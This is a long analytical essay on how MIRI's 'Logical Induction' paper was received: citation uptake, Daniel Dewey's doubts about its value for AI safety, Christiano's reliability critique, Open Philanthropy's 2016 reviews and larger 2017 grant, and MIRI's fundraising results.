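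The best one can do under these rules is a set of probabilities that a program approaches in the limit, with no way to tell how close it is. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite reasoners. They conclude that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest using "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other.

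*Logical Induction* had offered a candidate ten years earlier. Its limiting prices are exactly the kind that Mercier and colleagues show to be the best possible, and the prices on any given day are computable because they don't have to be coherent yet. Its open worlds resemble the suggested impossible worlds, since they may contradict theorems that nobody has proved yet. Mercier and colleagues might reject the candidate because its guarantees also come without a useful rate. But their reference list includes nothing by Garrabrant and his co-authors, though it does include Hacking and Garber on logical omniscience.

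Keywords in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity are another small sign of slow uptake. In August 2025, the 2016 report by Garrabrant and colleagues was the only one in the archive with the keyword "logical uncertainty". Authors choose their own keywords, so complexity theorists may have worked on related questions under other names, but they had not taken up MIRI's term for the problem.

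### Was the uptake slow for a paper of this kind?

Much of the interest has come from people concerned with AI safety. Kusum wrote on a PIBBSS fellowship, a program for research related to AI safety, and Levine's survey is an appeal on behalf of that field. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, lists two gaps that others might fill: the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. The February 2018 Cambridge session on Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm was part of a series called Engineering Safe AI. These examples suggest that Lewis's worry about a narrow audience remained partly justified, although the audience had grown well beyond MIRI's former staff. They are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all the citing authors had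 no ties to MIRI.

A citation total would be hard to interpret without a similar paper for comparison, and it would count a passing mention the same as a new theorem. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is a reasonable comparison, since it is also a theoretical result from MIRI in 2016. A journal accepted it, and Levine's survey gives much more space to the line of work it belongs to than to logical induction. Levine reports that other researchers have used computers to check proofs of cooperation between programs, and poses an open problem about how long a proof two copies of FairBot must be able to search for before they cooperate. Logical induction gets one paragraph in the survey and no open problem.

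The difference may depend more on how easily others can continue the work than on its depth. A mathematician can take the bounded FairBot, pick a proof system and start calculating. Someone who wants to improve on logical induction must first learn a long construction, and then has no algorithm fast enough to experiment with. Theory can also spread slowly. Defensive forecasting is much easier to use, yet a new survey of it still appeared twenty years after the 2005 paper. By the end of 2026 logical induction had a small following that was still producing new results, which is more than Lewis expected from the precedent of MIRI's decision theory. It had not become a standard reference, even among people working on the problem it addresses.

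## The view that the mathematics is good but of doubtful use for AI safety

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, thought well of MIRI's researchers but gave their kind of theory only about a 10% chance of helping much with AI safety. He posted his reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2017. His estimate was for highly reliable agent design as a whole, which included logical uncertainty as one of four strands.

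Dewey's post doesn't mention *Logical Induction*, and the expert reviews he relied on were of earlier MIRI papers. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, did write about logical inductors in the comments. Dewey's numbers are therefore his estimates of how much a whole program of such theorems would help if it succeeded, and don't assess this particular theorem.

### From 20% to 10%

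Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for MIRI's program, and in the end fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.
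4. The way to avoid this is to understand reasoning and decision-making deeply first.

He agreed that Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, largely for MIRI's reasons. But he doubted that MIRI's eventual theory would describe the systems people actually built.

He first gave MIRI's program about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems by the time advanced AI became possible, assuming that the program had matured and that people had done relatively little other alignment research. He then lowered the estimate to about 10% to account for other research, some of which he was about 75% confident was more promising. He thought the lower figure was the one that mattered for decisions. Halving the estimate implies that he expected other work to make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would have helped.

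The other work Dewey had in mind was mostly Christiano's proposal to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system wouldn't need to copy human judgment perfectly, and it could check with people when a situation was unfamiliar. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, Dewey expected some of them to appear in weaker systems, while researchers could still respond, though he admitted that some failures would give no such warning.

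Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason to fund some of this research, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's staff, and thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

### No precedent and few champions

Dewey looked for a case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped someone design the system, or explain or fix its faults, and found none. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, which were most similar to MIRI's work, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way, but he considered this a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

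In theory, one can describe Solomonoff's predictor as the ideal that a neural network approximates when it learns to predict its next input. Dewey suspected that the concepts in such a description would be too far from what happens inside the network to explain how it works or might fail. He also worried that any version that needed little enough computation to be usable would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

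This second worry is serious for logical induction. In 2026 a researcher in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, proposed two lines of work based on the theory and conceded that its criterion was "total overkill". The algorithm has to include every efficient trader, even one that trades on a tiny scale, because small but endless gains would still violate the criterion. An algorithm that has to try everything is hard to approximate. The researcher suggested requiring protection only against traders with short descriptions, but had no version that felt principled.

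Soares replied to Dewey that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching through a tree of possible actions. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with the theories of Bayes, Shannon and Turing. These are better examples of useful theory, but not quite what Dewey was asking for, because probability theory is a tool for designing many systems and doesn't completely describe any one of them.

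Dewey's other main argument was that few AI researchers championed this work. He expected good basic science of AI to win over a reasonable number of them, even if its style was unfamiliar. He mostly rejected the idea that MIRI's position outside academia explained the lack of interest. The outside reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and found some of the work impressive. Other topics MIRI had promoted, such as how to build a system that lets people correct it, had attracted academic researchers.

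He then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Yet far fewer professional philosophers advocated it than he would expect for such work, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't apply this explanation to the rest of MIRI's program because he had no similar expert testimony that it was good science of AI.

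Aaronson had publicly praised the logical induction paper, so some of that testimony did exist. The shortage of supporters in AI is therefore weak evidence against the mathematics, but better evidence about its usefulness, which Aaronson's praise didn't cover.

The advisers' opinion was probably Dewey's most important evidence on this point. A commenter pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on the 2016 grant had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it, and suggested that they might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano knew MIRI's work as well as anyone outside the institute and had pursued its approach before changing direction.

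### How a logical inductor can learn the wrong rule

Christiano wrote that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors "have reliability problems that are analogous to reliability problems for machine learning". He gave no worked example there.

Suppose someone uses a logical inductor to judge statements of the form "program n deletes no files", and two traders hold nearly all the money in the market. Trader A analyzes everything a program does, while B only checks whether the program contains the standard delete command. In the first 1,000 programs, every deletion uses that command, so both traders are right every time and neither takes money from the other. B is simpler and comes four places earlier in the algorithm's list, so it trades at 16 times the scale, say with $16,000 to A's $1,000.

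Program 1,001 destroys files by overwriting them. Trader A puts the probability that it deletes no files at 0.05, and trader B puts it at 0.95. If each trader's order is its wealth times the gap between its own estimate and the price, the orders cancel out when the price is the average of the two estimates, weighted by wealth:

price = (1,000 × 0.05 + 16,000 × 0.95) / 17,000 ≈ 0.90

The inductor is 90% confident in a false statement after 1,000 correct answers. Once the deductive process disproves the statement, B has lost about $760 to A. The next time such a program appears, the price is still about 0.86. If these programs keep appearing, B keeps losing money and the price becomes accurate, as the theorems require. But someone who ran program 1,001 because of the first price has already lost the files.

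Neural networks have the same problem. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. The paper concludes that standard testing can't assure us that a widely deployed, generally intelligent system is safe.

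A related fault arises when an inductor guides decisions. Garrabrant has shown that the order in which the algorithm lists its traders can lead an agent to take $5 when it could have had $10, because the early traders can make the better option look so bad that the agent never tries it.

Christiano thought that the most promising remedies would work for both kinds of system. Researchers might learn to look inside a hypothesis, or to recognize and exclude the kinds that fail badly in new situations. They might also search for inputs that cause errors, or let a system act only when several predictors agree. He thought this overlap was good news for the relevance of MIRI's research, since it could connect the work with mainstream machine learning, but also a reason to work on the shared difficulties before logical uncertainty or decision theory. A commenter replied that if an ideal reasoner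 has such a flaw, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one instead of patching it.

### MIRI's defense

Soares had already answered part of this in 2015, when he wrote in *MIRI's Approach* that the point of understanding a problem formally "is not to run the resulting algorithms". His main example was probability theory. He argued that researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without it, but would have lacked the tools to analyze them. For instance, they couldn't have looked for possibilities that a system can never learn because it gives them a prior probability of zero. Philosophers and mathematicians had run into paradoxes about chance for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov and others put the subject on firm foundations.

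Soares also explained that MIRI chose its problems by asking what people couldn't do even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter that has to make as much diamond as possible. Solomonoff's method would give it hypotheses that predict its observations, but the computer couldn't look inside one to find the carbon atoms and estimate how much diamond a plan would produce. Logical induction doesn't help with this part of the problem, since its traders are arbitrary programs too.

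In his 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares repeated his argument that any realistic system would face logical uncertainty and that designers needed to understand how the system handled it. He wrote that MIRI's reason for working on the problem was not that it had a particular disaster in mind. He compared early design mistakes to a decision in the 1970s by the makers of the programming language C about how to mark the end of a piece of text, which looked minor but was still causing security holes decades later.

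Dewey and MIRI may have been arguing about different claims. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) separates several reasons for doing this research. The most modest is that it is of some use, whatever else people work on. A second is "deconfusion", the hope that people who are less confused about reasoning will more easily notice and fix safety problems, even without a finished theory. More ambitious reasons require a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from scratch, or to predict how any agent will behave.

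They say that Dewey's objections apply to the ambitious versions, while several MIRI researchers had argued for deconfusion. Soares, for example, expected progress on these problems to help "in a gestalt way" with many known kinds of failure.

Rice and Manheim report an argument against deconfusion by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who says that an imprecise theory is too many steps removed from a real system to help align it. Others say that machine learning research also reduces confusion and may do so better.

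Logical induction removed one confusion by showing that a single reasoner can both learn frequencies and respect logical relations before it has a proof. But MIRI's defense still lacks an example of this making a difference to someone working on an AI system, while probability theory has many such examples.

### Christiano returns to uncertain mathematics

Five years after his comment, Christiano was working on a closely related problem. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how to turn an informal mathematical argument into a reasonable estimate. They introduce the heuristic estimator, which bases its estimate on the arguments it is given.

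Their main example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, as in Yuan's example. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This count grows without limit, so the conjecture looks true. The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even. A good estimator should accept the first argument and drop the second once it is given this objection.

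Christiano and colleagues note that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its probability for the conjecture just because someone had found the argument. It would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. Their point is close to Corfield's 2016 objection, and they wanted to use the answer on machine learning systems.

They suggest starting with small logic circuits and estimating how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In one example, treating every component as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the true figure is 25% because two of the components share an input. An estimator's answer should improve when the shared input is pointed out. A good estimator could also estimate the probability of outputs so rare that random testing would almost never find them.

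This work supports MIRI in one respect, because one of the best-informed skeptics came to think that uncertain reasoning about mathematics deserved its own research program. It also supports Dewey, because the skeptic didn't build that program on logical induction. He and his co-authors thought logical induction might at most help clarify the standards for judging a heuristic estimator.

### Betting against language models

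The practical work that most resembles logical induction uses bets to test large language models, neural networks trained to predict text. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, the guaranteed profit in their setup is about one cent on a market with a $1 subsidy. They counted a guaranteed profit of that size or more as a failure.

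They ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from eight models. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate about events whose outcomes were known. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. This is useful because one can check consistency immediately but may have to wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

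Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its answers until they passed certain checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. The theory of logical induction gives some reason to expect this. A logical inductor's prices become accurate because no efficient trader can exploit them, and stopping only a few particular traders from doing so guarantees much less. But the theory doesn't provide a computationally practical way to stop the rest.

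Other researchers have tried the kind of description that Dewey thought would be of little use. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a language model as a particular Turing machine (an idealized computer), because even the model's random choices of words come from a deterministic number generator. In an online exchange the same year, one researcher guessed that training leads a model to do something between Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Another doubted that current models approximate either, and thought it more accurate to say that they favor small circuits that fit the data. They had not settled whether the comparison was accurate, let alone whether it could help to find faults.

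### Later judgments by people close to the work

Benson-Tilsen, who helped write the paper, called the framework "a large step forward" in 2016. Later, looking back on about ten years of agent foundations research, he called logical induction a "genius technical insight" but said he didn't think it was that valuable for aligning advanced AI. He considered it about as valuable for that purpose as "random philosophy", and expected most people to disagree.

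By then Benson-Tilsen had changed his mind about what to work on. According to *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), a podcast description, he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project after seven years at MIRI. He wants to stop the development of human-level AI and use genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. He may rate logical induction low partly because of how difficult he now thinks alignment is as a whole.

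Others in the discussion viewed the result more favorably. One credited it with real progress on logical uncertainty, but didn't think the decade's work as a whole amounted to a clear 10% of what was needed. Another ranked Garrabrant's contributions among the most valuable of the period. This person agreed that the contributions did little beyond establishing better foundations, but said this had been the aim and that faulting them for not aligning an AI system was "moving the goalposts".

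That is a fair defense of Garrabrant, since Soares had said in 2016 that the theorem was one step and not a tool for alignment. But it doesn't answer Dewey's question of whether further steps would lead to anything useful.

### Have events since 2017 favored either side?

Developments since then have supported Dewey's doubts about whether the theory would apply. He wrote that much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of the time. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that their developers didn't derive from a formal theory of reasoning. By his own argument, the original 20% should now be lower.

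The second step of his estimate, that training on human examples and approval might leave little need for theory, has held up less well. Developers now use such training on a huge scale, but researchers still can't confidently predict how the resulting systems will behave in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for a mathematical science of alignment for this reason, which is close to what Soares asked for in 2015.

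However, the theory that people now ask for starts from trained networks, whereas MIRI started from an ideal reasoner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to understand how patterns in the training data shape the structure of a network. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks researchers which training methods make a network more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively, and whether a model of training could predict how sensitive the network is to its data.

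Dewey had said that attempts to apply results like MIRI's to existing AI systems would be most likely to raise his estimate. By the end of 2026, nobody appears to have used logical induction to find or fix a fault in a trained network.

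## How one expert review changed Open Philanthropy's judgement

Dewey's doubts rested partly on a review that Open Philanthropy organized before its first grant to MIRI in 2016. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it asked twelve people to read samples. Four were its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The other eight were outsiders: seven computer science professors and a graduate student. They were unimpressed by most of what they read, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

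A year later, one machine learning researcher's review of *Logical Induction* helped to raise that support to $1.25 million a year.

### Three papers or five?

Dewey wrote of a review of five MIRI papers, but Open Philanthropy published reviews of only three because MIRI had not finished the other two. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Three were complete papers: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on proof-producing reflection in HOL. The fourth, *Optimal Predictors*, was an unfinished draft, and MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction.

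No outsider reviewed logical induction, because there was no paper to send yet and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review for internal use. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy effectively replied that it would wait for the paper.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict the reviews before they came in. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would consider each work "good", "meh" or "bad":

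| Work | Outside reviews | Did Open Philanthropy publish them? | Soares's chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection in HOL | 1 | Yes | 10% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | No | 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | Yes | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | Yes | 8% |
| Logical induction | None | – | No estimate |

(Open Philanthropy counted eight outside reviewers but only seven outside reviews, and did not explain the difference.)

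### What the reviewers thought of the precursor papers

The published reviews are collected in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was working on how to make decisions with limited computing power. This reviewer liked the general subject but not the paper, and raised five objections:

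- The paper gave no good reason for wanting the particular properties it proved.
- The algorithm needed doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps.
- Someone who had to act after a short calculation could not tell how close the current probability was to its final value. The reviewer suspected that no program could work this out.
- Statements that the axioms leave open might get probabilities of no use to anyone.
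- There was no obvious way to include prior beliefs.

*Logical Induction* answers the first objection well, since it derives a long list of properties from one requirement. It doesn't answer the second or third. Its algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved something close to what the reviewer suspected. A reader who cared mainly about what a reasoner believes after a limited time would have had little reason to prefer the later paper.

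The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The second outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers found *Inductive Coherence* better written than the average conference paper, but doubted that it addressed safety. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and a system that meets the paper's standard could assign certainty to a false statement now, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time. The adviser preferred research on the faults of existing methods. For example, Q-learning, a common way of training systems through rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation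 is, and researchers had recently found a version that corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worse. The first outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs and wrote that the results could not be considered established, though they could probably be repaired. One gap came from a rule that limits the chance of a random total reaching some number M. The rule holds only if M is fixed in advance, but the paper used it with an M that depended on chance. The rule can then fail, because M could be the total itself, which the total always reaches. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications of two other steps the reviewer had questioned.

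This reviewer also asked why the paper had not used the standard method of giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the authors had designed their coin-toss example so that this method would fail. The reviewer seems to have missed part of the argument on this point.

The two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard the result was. The first thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce it in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares called the second review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He later said on the Effective Altruism Forum that his colleagues had finished the proof in less than a week, and the hard part had been seeing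 which problem to pose.

None of the four outside reviews of the precursor papers amounts to a "good", roughly as Soares had expected. If two reviewers judge independently and each has a 20% chance of saying "good", there is a 64% chance that neither does. If each has an 8% chance, that rises to 85%. His other predictions were less accurate. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, and he underestimated the HOL paper.

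The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of proofs. This adviser was technically impressed in 2016 but not won over, which makes the effect of the 2017 review more surprising.

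### The comparison with a graduate student

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It considered the HOL paper a notable exception and reported mixed opinions of *Optimal Predictors*. It also asked its advisers about the papers' total output, which it compared to what one might expect from an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

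This sentence became the best-known part of the assessment, but people easily read too much into it because it describes only the reviewed papers, not all of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also avoided older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was now judging MIRI's research. Only one of the four advisers, Christiano, had seen the logical induction result, so it probably had little influence on the comparison.

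Even Lewis, who was otherwise inclined to think very poorly of MIRI's output, thought the remark harsh given how Open Philanthropy had chosen the papers. A donor who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford called it unfair because much of MIRI's work consisted of stating problems precisely for the first time, after which the solution may be easy. But a commenter pointed out that the reviewers had also considered how well MIRI had stated the problem. Several had asked whether the definitions made sense and whether the theorems were relevant to the problem MIRI cared about.

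### Did MIRI send the wrong papers?

Lewis thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake. Everyone knew outsiders doubted the technical quality of its work, so it should have sent the papers that academics would admire most. Soares himself had expected outside reviewers to like the grain of truth paper best.

Soares replied that MIRI had offered that paper and Open Philanthropy had declined it because it did not meet other criteria. He described the rest as an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and Soares had counted the two precursor papers as a single result because he was interested in how they related. Outside reviewers each read one paper and could not see that relationship. Soares thought he had warned Beckstead that the papers were poor evidence of technical ability. By his account, Beckstead's team took him to mean only that the outside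 reviews would be uninformative, and gave weight to its own advisers' opinions of the papers.

With hindsight, Soares would have sent the grain of truth paper and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Those papers would probably have improved the verdict on technical quality. They would have improved the verdict on relevance less, because they belonged to the same research program, which the advisers doubted.

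The two men also disagreed about why the reviewers were unimpressed. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not appreciate the work without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, a poor review is weak evidence about MIRI either way. Lewis found it easier to believe that the research was mediocre or misdirected. Dewey had worked with MIRI's researchers before and had spent about 100 hours on their agenda, so he was as well placed as any outsider to understand them. Soares said that he too was surprised by the gap between Dewey's views and his own, and he blamed his own explanations. He had gone a long time without asking Dewey to repeat back what he had understood, and a draft Dewey wrote midway revealed many misunderstandings.

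### Why the second grant was larger

The release of *Logical Induction* gave Open Philanthropy the written result it had been waiting for. On its grant page of October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than expected. One was a "very positive review" of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher who met three criteria:

- The researcher was interested in AI safety.
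- At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding.
- The machine learning community generally did so too.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted this description as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had since funded more work in AI safety. In 2016 it had made few grants in the field, and it worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the figure that best signalled its attitude. By late 2017 it had made several more grants in the field, so a large sum for MIRI would stand out less, whether or not MIRI had published anything in the meantime.

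The new grant was $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old annual amount. The figure was largely based on MIRI's budget. MIRI said it had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and $1.25 million was half of that. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organization's costs, to keep it from depending on a single funder. It made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

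The first grant had covered about a quarter of MIRI's budget of roughly $2 million. A quarter of the new $2.5 million estimate would have been $625,000 a year. Most of the increase therefore came from Open Philanthropy's decision to pay for half of MIRI's work instead of a quarter, and the rest came from MIRI's growth.

The review explains only part of the $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy had already said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the first grant, and three more years at the old rate would have cost $1.5 million. The other $2.25 million reflects the review, a weaker concern about endorsement, and MIRI's larger budget, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much each reason contributed.

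Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would not generally offer any lab a comparable grant "on the basis of this consideration alone". It already had other reasons to support MIRI, including MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its distinctive views, its history in the field and values close to Open Philanthropy's own. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, and with inspiring or helping others who went on to do useful work. A new group with the same theorem and review would probably have received much less.

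### What changed and what did not

After the review, Open Philanthropy considered the case "much more robust" that MIRI's research "has a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That claim took into account how different the research was from other work on AI safety. The balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value.

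These two statements are compatible. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that a research program is of the right kind, and that a program of the right kind has a 10% chance of being extremely valuable. The overall chance is then 4%. If a trusted expert's opinion raises the 40% to 80%, the overall chance doubles to 8%. These numbers are invented, though Dewey had given his own estimate of about 10% three months before the grant. A funder looking for small chances of very large benefits can reasonably give more money after such a change while still expecting the research to fail.

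The new judgement doesn't fit easily with what Open Philanthropy had earlier said it would look for. In 2016 it planned a fuller reassessment after two years. It expected to renew its support then only if it saw a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of MIRI's theory, impressive results from the newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. A private review of a theorem doesn't clearly supply any of these. But Open Philanthropy had also said it might think better of MIRI once it could examine the logical induction result properly, and the new judgement is consistent with that.

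Open Philanthropy did not withdraw its other 2016 criticisms on the 2017 page. It had complained that MIRI communicated undiplomatically, making some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, and that MIRI had little contact with academia and little practical experience with machine learning. A good theorem doesn't resolve these complaints, although a machine learning researcher's admiration may have slightly eased the one about academia.

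### How much can one unpublished review show?

Open Philanthropy had an advantage over anyone else judging the reviewer's praise because it knew who the reviewer was and could read the reasoning. It also had no obvious wish to flatter MIRI, having published a long list of reservations about it a year earlier. Its change of mind is therefore better evidence than more praise from MIRI's supporters would be.

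The review is also relevant to the dispute between Lewis and Soares. A highly regarded outsider became excited about MIRI's work, which suggests that earlier reviewers were less enthusiastic at least partly because the papers they read were weaker. It is harder to tell whether the review supports MIRI's claim that outsiders needed long discussions first, because Open Philanthropy did not say how much contact the reviewer had with MIRI.

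The main difficulty is selection, because Open Philanthropy didn't say whether it commissioned the review or how many other people it asked. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 10% chance of being very enthusiastic about a mediocre paper. If a funder asks one such person, enthusiasm is fairly strong evidence that the paper is better than mediocre. If it asks ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic about a mediocre paper, so a single glowing review is only weak evidence. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found no comparable enthusiast, which implies that it had been looking, but the earlier reviewers had read different papers.

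An interest in AI safety may also make a reviewer more sympathetic to MIRI. This is probably a minor problem here, because Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers also took AI safety seriously and most of them remained unconvinced.

A more serious limit is that outsiders don't know what the reviewer praised. The reviewer may have checked the proofs, admired the idea, or argued that the theory would help with safety, and these would support different conclusions. A reputation in machine learning is also better evidence that someone can judge forecasting methods than that they know logic or defensive forecasting.

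In early 2018 a philosopher of science who studies how institutions fund research asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria. Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment had depended largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The philosopher then complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a grant seven times the size of the first had a far shorter explanation. She argued that a panel should assess such grants, because any one reviewer may have a bias or a blind spot, and that an open call for proposals would show whether somebody else could do the work better.

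Others defended the decision. One commenter argued that most of the reasons for funding MIRI were already in the 2016 assessment, so the second page only had to explain what had changed. This commenter also thought that panels favor choices that are easy to defend, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to back unusual ideas, and that an open call would tempt existing groups to relabel their current work. A third participant accepted that Open Philanthropy need not use panels but still thought it had explained too little in this case.

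The defenders have a good case that a private funder may act on evidence it can't publish, but this doesn't help anyone else judge MIRI. The 2016 reviewers who criticized MIRI's earlier papers were anonymous too, but readers could see their arguments. Soares could therefore show that one of them had overlooked an example, and everyone else could see that the same reviewer had found a real gap in a proof. Nobody can test the 2017 review in this way, though it is the most influential praise of MIRI's best paper.

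Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI partly because of the review, so anyone who cites an outstanding researcher's admiration for the paper and a major funder's grant as separate evidence is partly counting the same opinion twice.

### Lewis loses a bet

Lewis had made his $1,000 even-odds bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher in the effective altruism community. Shulman would win if Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI evaluated its research more favorably. The loser would pay the winner's chosen charity.

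Lewis later reported that he had lost, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI. Lewis called himself wiser but poorer, and took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better on an important problem than he had believed.

The bet is a useful record because both men made it before the second grant, when Lewis had good reason to expect another poor verdict. But they had bet on Open Philanthropy's opinion, and its evaluation only had to be better than the one from 2016. Shulman could therefore win even if the funder's page said it was still sceptical. One private review also didn't show that the result had caught on among researchers, which was Lewis's other test.

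### Did other donors respond to the paper?

MIRI opened its only fundraiser of the year on 16 September 2016, four days after releasing *Logical Induction*, and listed the paper first among three major recent developments (MIRI 2016). With four days left, the fundraiser had raised about $384,000. Soares thought this was perhaps 35% to 60% of what he would have expected from past years.

Donations nearly doubled in the final week of the fundraiser. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reports a total of about $589,000 from some 250 donors, $160,000 short of the target. This was roughly 40% less than MIRI's fundraisers brought in during 2015 and about the same as in 2014.

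The number and timing of MIRI's fundraisers explain these figures better than donors' opinion of the paper does. MIRI ran two fundraisers in 2015 and only one in 2016, so the fairer comparison is with a single drive. The summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015), only about 7% more than the 2016 total. MIRI also suspected that many of its usual winter donors were waiting until the end of the year, and by 22 December later gifts had closed the gap.

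Open Philanthropy's first grant, which came ten days before the fundraiser opened, is another complication. Some donors may have thought that MIRI no longer needed their money, while others may have read the critical assessment and given elsewhere. Soares and Lewis discussed both possibilities without settling which mattered more. In the same weeks, Open Philanthropy announced support for a new center at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which gave donors new evidence that other groups were entering the field. Few donors could have read a 130-page paper in mathematical logic before deciding what to give.

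One donor who explained a first gift to MIRI that winter didn't mention logical induction. The donor's reasons were that MIRI had become better at explaining its work, that other groups were now building links with mainstream AI research, and that MIRI was short of money while those groups were mostly short of people. The only mathematics the donor singled out for praise was MIRI's work on the foundations of game theory.

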